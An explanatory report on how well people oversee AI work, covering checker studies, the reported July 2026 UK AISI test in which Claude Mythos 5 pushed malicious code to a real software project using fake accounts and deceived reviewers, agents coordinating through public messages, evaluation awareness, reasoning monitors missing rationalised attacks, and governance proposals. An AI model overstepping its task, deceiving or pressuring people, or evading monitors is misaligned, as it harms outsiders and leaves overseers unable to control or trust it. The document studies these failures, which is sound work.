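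Outperforming the better partner is a demanding standard, since an office may not know in advance which partner that is. Still, although the technology changed between the two analyses, both found that AI usually improves people's work but that adding a human partner often doesn't improve a strong AI's work.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It analyses 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 39%. With either model, people scored higher than they or the model did alone. They improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers.

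Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw the AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. A checker who can only approve or reject a finished result is in a position closer to theirs than to that of the people who conversed with the AI. The models in those conversations also left much more room for improvement than the best current models would on questions of this kind.

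### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

If an AI can signal when it is unsure, people can focus on those cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 AI-written sentences that needed fact-checking. Their AI checker judged each sentence 50 times, and they measured its confidence by the share of verdicts that matched. When the share was 62% or lower, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority verdict of several people. On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%.

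Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence as well led them to trust it too much. The benefit of the evidence faded as the raters gained practice, so an arrangement that works at first may need changing later.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reported much less encouraging results from a wider test, with questions on general knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so dividing them perfectly between the AI and people could have added at most 8.9 points. Dividing them by confidence added 0.4 points. The model, GPT-5-mini, was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so the experimenters, like Gans's user who can't see the known points,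 had little way to tell which answers to trust.

The table adds a trial that Margondai and colleagues cite, in which doctors worked through diagnostic cases with and without GPT-4.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (Jain and colleagues) | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3%, or 91.3% with evidence |
| Mixed questions (Xu and colleagues) | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Diagnosis (cited by Margondai and colleagues) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

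The doctors gained almost nothing from an assistant that scored 92%. They must often have disregarded answers that were better than their own, which is the opposite of the consultants' problem.

How well a system signals its errors can matter more than how many it makes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

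### Why checkers miss errors

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, a habit researchers call automation bias. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Their accuracy was about 80% when the suggestions were right and between 20% and 45% when they were wrong. Experience protected them only partly. Better AI can also make people less careful. In another experiment, recruiters given a high-quality AI read résumés less closely and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

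*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent on short programming tasks, some of which contained a planted defect that the available tests did not catch. The participants were told that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the program was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

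In the office example, a checker with this record would not be worth employing even on the weak half, where the break-even point is 43%. Ordinary errors may be easier to find than defects hidden on purpose. But these participants wore eye-tracking glasses in a laboratory, and were probably more attentive than someone who has already approved dozens of changes that day.

Time spent on a task was a better sign of success than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. A visible failure also made them more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit a familiar difficulty with reliable systems, which is that the checker has just seen the machine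 be right several times in a row.

Agents can also give human checkers too much to review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one permission request after another stop reading them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a system at the payments company Stripe that produces more than 1,300 code changes a week. One reviewer working 40 hours a week would have less than two minutes for each.

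### Checkers who lose skill or never had it

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest cases and takes away the practice they need to handle them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them.

There is still little evidence that relying on AI weakens people's skills. The best-known study followed experienced doctors at clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found a type of growth that can become cancerous fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. Margondai and colleagues raise serious objections to this study. It included only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect the result, and other measures of the doctors' performance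 did not clearly fall. Research on calculators in schools found that they improved pupils' skills. Aviation is a more worrying precedent. Pilots who rely on automation keep their manual skills but get worse at working out what has gone wrong and what to do next, which is closer to what a checker does.

Some checkers know less than the system from the start. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with reasons, to questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions. They did not get reliably better at rejecting its mistakes.

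One proposed remedy is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less knowledgeable judge. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which such debates raised judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. The debaters there had information the judges lacked, and in other settings the gains shrank or disappeared.

### When a test or a second model does better

An automatic test is better than a human checker when somebody can say in advance what would count as an error. Proof checkers are the extreme case, but even a test that is far from perfect can be the better choice because it takes so little time. Suppose a test in the office example took one minute of someone's time and caught 70% of the errors on the weak half. The errors it missed would add 7 minutes per task, for a total of 8, compared with 10 for a person who never misses anything. Adding that person after the test would take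 10 minutes to save 7. Tests can also show people where to look, since participants in the coding experiment readily spotted defects that made a test fail.

A second model is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two models each get 10% of tasks wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of tasks. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared predictions of how well new ventures would do. Adding the best human forecaster to the best model did not improve its predictions, while adding a second model improved them very slightly. The comparison covered only forecasts that people and models made separately, and they might have been more accurate if they had discussed their forecasts.

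Vaccaro and colleagues had an Anthropic model recheck samples of the screening that OpenAI's models did for their meta-analysis. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about which full papers to include. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but reading all 15,000 records would have taken the labor that the models were meant to save. They acknowledge that models from different companies may still share errors, in which case agreement between them is weak evidence that the decisions were correct.

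People are still better than models at judging what somebody wanted, as with the shop that only meant to stop posting catalogues. They are also safer judges of taste, because Epoch found that models prefer their own output. None of these experiments tested an agent that deliberately hides its errors, which is a harder problem.

### Moving people to other points in the work

Margondai and colleagues conclude that human judgement should shift from producing the work to specifying it, handling exceptions, evaluating results and taking responsibility. They expect people who don't practise to lose the ability to check results more readily than the ability to choose goals. In their view, organisations should openly automate the rest of the work instead of adding a person to every step for appearances.

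The experiments lend this some support. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that such experiments may also differ in other ways. A person contributes something the AI lacks by deciding what a report is for, but probably not by rereading the arithmetic. However, Margondai and colleagues concede that the shift is barely visible in data on actual jobs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that nearly all the evidence on oversight predates agents that can work for long periods, and that researchers have rarely tested whether it applies to them.

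An organisation can test its own checkers without waiting for that research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that human oversight is another stage of verification, and that somebody has to establish how reliable it is. Margondai and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the work and counting how many the checkers find. If they find 20 out of 50, the office in the example would save time overall by dropping the check, or by giving the checkers longer if they would then find many more. The planted errors would have to resemble the AI's own, which change with every new model.

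## Agents that misbehave and proposals to keep people in charge

The AI systems in those experiments made mistakes, but none tried to deceive the person checking the work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well agents could break into a practice computer network. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project unconnected to the network and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that the attempt harmed anyone.

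### A test that reached real people

AISI had run a "capture the flag" challenge, in which an agent must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work, to measure the most the models could do. This was common practice among testers. Mythos 5 therefore did not escape from anything, and the public could not have used it in this configuration.

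The misbehaviour started on 25 July, but AISI had no monitor designed to watch the runs live. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and ended every run within an hour. AISI then found that ten runs included 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other two were by GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating had spoiled METR's measurements in June. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

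The worst run began with a mistake by the testers. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's findings, reports that the instructions wrongly prohibited the intended route into the network. After trying permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 concluded that a machine in the network would download software from a public project, and tried to get its own code into that project. An outside developer ran some of the model's code in isolation and warned the maintainers. The model then used a second false identity to vouch for the change. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an honest mistake, appeared to fix them and then tried to put the malicious code back. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

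The faulty instructions explain only part of this behavior. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it was unclear whether a model with alignment training needed such an instruction.

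One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts that agent had left behind. The powerful AI Amodei describes would run in millions of copies that can cooperate. A supervisor who watches one agent at a time could miss this kind of contact.

AISI attributes much of the outcome to alert people and warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The maintainer did better than most of the checkers in the coding experiments, but had been warned by someone who had run the code. One refusal does not show how often maintainers would catch such an attempt.

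### What the model did when it had the facts

Mythos 5 had referred to the maintainers as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If the model had simply been mistaken, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of AISI's test of this explanation.

When an agent on a long task fills its context window, it replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 corrections, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They let the model continue from the edited summary while another AI system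 generated realistic responses to its actions, so nothing reached the outside world. They also questioned the model directly from the same starting point.

With about four corrections, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But telling the model its target was real did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 corrections, it still attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still went ahead in three of 25 runs.

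The ban therefore worked far better than the facts did, so anyone running an agent has good reason to state its limits explicitly. But three in 25 is a high rate of disobedience, and with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A ban also covers only what someone anticipated, and AISI had not expected its agents to act against strangers.

Anthropic ran its own replays, also without real internet access. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points in the run. The figure fell to 13% when Anthropic rewrote part of the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to outsiders. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" had built up.

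These results fit AISI's better than they seem to. AISI's summary was taken after Mythos 5 had settled on the attack, so AISI's replays resemble Anthropic's later ones. Anthropic's early edit also changed the model's reasoning, not just the facts it had, so either the timing or the kind of edit could explain the large effect. If the timing explains it, a person who reviews an agent's plan before it starts can change what it does with a warning, but someone who steps in halfway through needs the power to switch it off.

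### Whether a gap in knowledge explains it

Mythos 5 could write the code and run a multi-step campaign around it. When asked separately, it often answered that attacking would do harm. Its behavior is therefore hard to explain by a lack of knowledge.

A model may correctly answer, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, yet fail to use that knowledge during a long and difficult task. In tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, the share of attacking runs that contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. The size of the mismatch between answers and actions also depends on the question. Six of seven models frequently attacked in situations where they had answered that a real person would suffer, but only three showed a clear mismatch when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

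Mythos 5 gave poor arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured carrying on. In about 90% of its answers, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, although many human programmers keep such files. In about a third, it argued that the exercise must be solvable, so the designers must have intended this route. It sometimes cited the 2026 date as a sign that the setting was invented.

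Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, and random errors would sometimes have pointed towards the maintainer being real. Both points count against calling this an ability gap, though that reading is reasonable, since a better reasoner would have rejected those arguments. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. This remains a hypothesis because they have no access to the details of that training.

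Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had not seen such manipulation of real people in any earlier incident or internal test. It thought the model had overstepped its task somewhat less than when Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, because this time it had tried permitted methods first. Anthropic added that the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That is reassuring for customers, but it doesn't show how a model behaves without such safeguards.

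Monitors that read a model's reasoning may be less dependable. In a similar incident, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the reasoning made the attack look legitimate. Anthropic relies heavily on software to supervise its agents' research, and a model that rationalises an action can mislead that software unintentionally.

### Newer models behave better, at least in tests

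Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether the incident was a one-off. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined the reasons models gave when they did not try.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
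| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The two zeros have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it could not see how to carry out an attack, and its more capable successors attacked in 7% and then 32% of runs. The rate also rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. If a model holds back only because it lacks the skill to attack, making it more capable removes that restraint. The trend can reverse, however, as Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked.

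Anthropic's replays gave similar results. Newer models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays, although they had to continue from Mythos 5's transcript instead of their own. XenoSpectrum notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models recognised a test and behaved accordingly. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, much less often than the newer Anthropic models did.

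A different problem with GPT-6 Astra's result is that in 89% of runs, its output correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. The model might be more careful with real people, but its attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way.

AI models are recognising tests more often. In Anthropic's audits, an AI investigator reads signs of a model's internal activity, and another model judges whether awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic has published little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody outside the company can adjust the test results to account for the awareness.

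Even if the count of zero is accurate, the model could still misbehave many times when used at scale. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Opus 5.5 had 300 runs, and 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%, so the result only just rules out a true rate of 1% by the usual standard. At that rate, 10,000 similar tasks would produce about 100 attempts at misbehaviour. AISI designed its scenarios to be tempting, so ordinary work should produce far fewer, but Amodei expects millions of copies of a model to be running.

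In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far but also more capable of working around restrictions. A model that breaks rules less often than its predecessor can still do more damage when it breaks them.

Other companies have had similar incidents. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) describes OpenAI models that escaped an isolated test environment to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and hacked into another company's systems. Anthropic examined four further incidents in which testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. This makes the behavior more excusable than in AISI's test. Anthropic also searched its records, using Claude to review 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other cases as serious. Nearly all of this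 evidence comes from hacking challenges, so we can infer little from it about how often an agent would misbehave while doing a firm's accounts.

### Who wants people in charge, and of what

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for the leading labs. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

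More than 1,100 people at AI companies had made a similar request earlier in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026. They urged the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow it down, which is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a broader British proposal, Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

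Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

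Chinese and British researchers led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a further set of recommendations from the World Internet Conference that does not represent any government's position. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, the paper recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before release and ensure that people can still take over, return the system to an earlier state or shut it down.

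| Proposal | Human role it protects | Would it apply to an AI without ability gaps? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs (Amodei) | Checking | Yes, if the tests still work on a model that recognises them |
| Power to block risky training (Amodei) | Authorising | Yes, with more at stake |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days (Amodei) | Authorising, with time for checking | Yes, since greater strength triggers it |
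| Tools for pacing AI development (employees) | Choosing goals and authorising | Yes |
| Manchester Compact (UK) | All but joining up work, in general terms | Yes |
| Guardrails and human control (Trump and Xi) | Probably authorising | Yes, as worded |
| Human involvement in military decisions (Bessent) | Authorising | Yes |
| Takeover, rollback and shutdown (World Internet Conference) | Authorising | Yes for rollback and shutdown; takeover needs people who can still do the work |

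None of these proposals would require a firm to keep people to supply context or connect the parts of a project. Only gaps in AI's abilities protect that role, so people will lose it if AI learns to do the work well. But the reasons for having people authorise what AI does grow stronger as systems get better at carrying out plans that nobody approved.

Most of the proposals apply to labs and governments, not to individual tasks. A company could follow all of Amodei's proposals and still let an agent work unsupervised for weeks, as his forecast describes. Individual tasks are also a concern because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision (AISI, 2026). Setting explicit limits and requiring approval before irreversible actions would help, whatever laws are passed.

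### Objections to the proposals

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping regulation to suit itself. The suspicion has some merit. Anthropic can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer can, and the backers of Amodei's September call for a slowdown included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who all run large AI companies.

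On the other hand, the plan would delay Anthropic's use of its own strongest models, and evaluators inside the company could see the kind of evidence it redacted from METR's report. Lawmakers could also reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small developers and having the government choose the evaluators. Even if Amodei's motives were entirely commercial, the case for monitoring how models behave would not depend on his word, because a government institute discovered what Mythos 5 had done.

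Outside testing is itself risky. The July incident happened during such a test, with safeguards off, and a legal requirement would lead more organisations to run powerful models that way. AISI has committed to running these challenges without internet access until it has stronger controls. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic and possibly easier for a model to recognise as tests.

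The 60-day wait could be long enough to catch a problem but far too short to find out whether a repair worked. Mythos 5 came out in June, so AISI found the misbehaviour within 60 days of the model's release. If the wait had started at release, Anthropic would have known about the misbehaviour before the model could help build a successor. But AISI published its analysis of the causes 87 days after the discovery, and it still could not say whether newer models had improved or had only learned to recognise tests.

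A law in one country would also leave labs elsewhere free to continue, so the employees asked for an international effort. Few governments are ready for one. The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Britain has no dedicated AI law, and according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham wants international principles to come first.

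The understanding between Washington and Beijing is weaker still. No written statement after the Shenzhen talks included Bessent's claim about military decisions, so neither government has a text to hold the other to. The two governments had earlier announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. It could give one government a warning if the other's agents began to act on real networks, as Mythos 5 did for three days before anyone at AISI noticed, but it would not keep anyone in control of an AI system.

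## Dated predictions and how they have fared

Anthropic's deadline for its forecast of powerful AI, early 2027, is near, and Amodei's definition leaves room to argue over whether the forecast has come true. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by Redwood Research in November 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a way to decide. He also worked out what should happen before the deadline if the forecast was right, so that people could start checking it a year early.

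### Greenblatt's test

Greenblatt inferred from Amodei's definition that powerful AI could do three things:

- automate AI research fully or almost fully, making progress at least about as fast as human researchers would
- do the same for research that scientists can carry out remotely, at any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields, once it has the necessary context
- take over the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there might not be enough chips to replace everyone at once

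The AI could still ask people an occasional question about priorities, as long as this did not delay the work much. This limit is more precise than Amodei's "clarification as necessary".

Greenblatt would call the forecast clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI was obviously incapable of all three. This test is generous to Anthropic, because he reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year and because any one of the three is enough to avoid a clear failure. If AI had automated AI research but still could not write an acceptable report for Epoch, the forecast would not count as clearly wrong, although that AI would fall well short of Amodei's definition.

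He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6% and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. A reasonable forecast with even odds can easily turn out wrong, which is one reason to look at earlier milestones too.

Outsiders may find the test hard to apply. Greenblatt expected AI research to be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for employees of an AI company. But Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence from METR's assessment this autumn, and the public might not learn that a lab had passed the test until months later.

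### The milestones for 2026

Anthropic had published no milestones apart from Amodei's prediction about code, so Greenblatt adapted *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. In it, AI reaches roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027. Greenblatt judged that the real world of October 2025 resembled the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before that point. Anthropic's forecast left only 17 months, until March 2027, so he compressed the scenario's remaining timeline to about 60% of its length (17/27 ≈ 0.63).

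His speed-ups are for research engineers, who build and run the software for AI experiments. A speed-up of 5 means AI is worth as much to the company as having all these engineers think, type and talk five times as fast.

| Date | Milestone | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast | Unclear |
| March 2026 | AI completes most tasks that take an engineer a day | Met, roughly |
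| June 2026 | Engineers almost 3 times as fast | Unclear |
| June 2026 | AI completes most two-week tasks | Probably missed |
| September 2026 | Engineers about 5 times as fast | Unclear |
| September 2026 | AI completes most tasks that take many months | Probably missed |
| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge new programs that are easy to check | Largely met, and early |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering | Not met by 5 December |

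Greenblatt suggested halving METR's time horizons to score the task lengths, because real tasks inside a company are harder for AI than METR's tasks. The early Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours, which halves to 8.7 hours, just over a working day. Anthropic was already using the model internally in late February, so the March milestone was roughly met.

A two-week task is 80 hours of work, which would correspond to 160 hours on METR's scale, and METR has no tasks that long. In June, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, so a ninefold jump since spring is unlikely. The best evidence on the September task milestone is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led only 26% of the company's research and development in August. That figure covers research as well as engineering, so Claude's share of the engineering was probably higher.

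The speed-ups are harder to score because the estimates differ widely. Anthropic's staff thought AI made them about four times as productive in spring, which would put them well past the March and June milestones. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, put the coding speed-up at only 2x in August. At the growth rate he assumed, it would have been about 1.5x in March, so by his figures engineers missed both milestones.

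By November, the September figure of 5 looked more plausible. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic, tried to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If better methods account for the whole doubling, they must be arriving roughly two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labour and chips for experiments, and if these matter equally,

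rate of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × chips)

If the chips stay the same, doubling the rate of research takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra settles on a labour speed-up of perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12-fold.

This estimate depends heavily on METR's figure of 2, which METR thought could be as low as 1.3. If better methods accounted for between half and two thirds of past progress, which fits Cotra's figures, a speed-up of 1.3 would require only 2.1 to 2.6 times the labour, before allowing for harder discoveries. Engineers would then have missed the September milestone by a wide margin.

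### Greenblatt's own forecasts

Greenblatt also said what he expected instead, and AI progress soon exceeded much of it. He cited a trend in METR's data that pointed to time horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026. The early Mythos Preview narrowly passed both by spring, if METR's noisy estimates are right.

Cotra also guessed too low. In January she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. Her 24-hour forecast may never be properly scored because METR has too few long tasks.

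Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look much like March 2026 in the compressed timeline, with engineers working 1.75 times as fast and AI completing tasks nearly a day long. AI had reached that task length by spring. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also expected AI research as a whole to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate is a doubling, mostly due to AI, which is far above that range, though its lower bound of 1.3 matches the top of the range.

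His largest error concerned programs that are easy to check. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. By March he thought it was about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), he describes giving agents two software projects that would each take a person 3 to 30 years. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on the projects. One of the programs rivalled a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code.

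Greenblatt attributes the result to the agents' ability to write tests and keep improving a program until it passes them. A bad decision seldom ruins the project, because a failing test exposes it and the agent can try again. He found that agents improved much more slowly at work that depends on judgement. They often declared themselves finished too soon, and he thought 15 minutes of human advice a day would help a great deal. His observations support the rival view, even though he had just shortened his forecasts.

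He nearly doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. His estimate for early 2027 was less sensitive to fast progress in coding. In November 2025 he had written that if AI met the June milestones, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to only about 15%. He thought that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only around 70%, and that the last few weaknesses could take a long time to fix.

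Cotra's tenfold speed-up and METR's finding fit that conversion fairly well so far. But Greenblatt helped Cotra with the modelling, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Greenblatt had given only a 15% chance that engineers would be more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

### Amodei's prediction about code

In March 2025, Amodei made a prediction with a much earlier deadline. He thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months. He did not say whether he meant code at Anthropic or everywhere.

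The prediction that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 failed when measured in lines. Greenblatt judged soon afterwards that AI probably wrote most of the code Anthropic's engineers committed, but not 90%. Claude's share at Anthropic was above 80% in May 2026 and above 90% that September, so the prediction came true between eight months and a year late even at a company that builds coding agents. AI was also not writing essentially all of Anthropic's code by March 2026, though Amodei had said only that it "may" be.

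Amodei later thought that counting the tasks AI does from end to end was a better measure than counting lines of code, but nobody has published such a count. In Anthropic's August ratings, no category of work reached the highest level of automation, which suggests that AI was far from doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks alone.

Anthropic also still employs software engineers. This does not contradict the prediction, because Amodei had not said engineers would be unnecessary by 2026. But anyone who took "90% of the code" to mean 90% fewer engineers would have been badly misled. When Greenblatt made his estimate, Anthropic staff thought Claude was making them only 20–40% faster, even though it was writing a large share of the code.

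### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, regularly publishes updates to its predicted dates for several milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI worth more to a lab than all its human software engineers.

The group first predicted this date from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore switched their main method to coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

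U(t) − 1 = (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, until May 2028.

Changing one number at a time shows which estimates matter most:

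| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 (top of METR's range) | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, so it hardly matters that nobody knows the exact target. The disagreement about present uplift matters more, because it moves the date by 20 months. The shorter doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction for Mythos Preview being unusually capable for its date. If staff exaggerate, the starting uplift is too high, but the doubling time may still be about right as long as they exaggerate by a similar amount each time.

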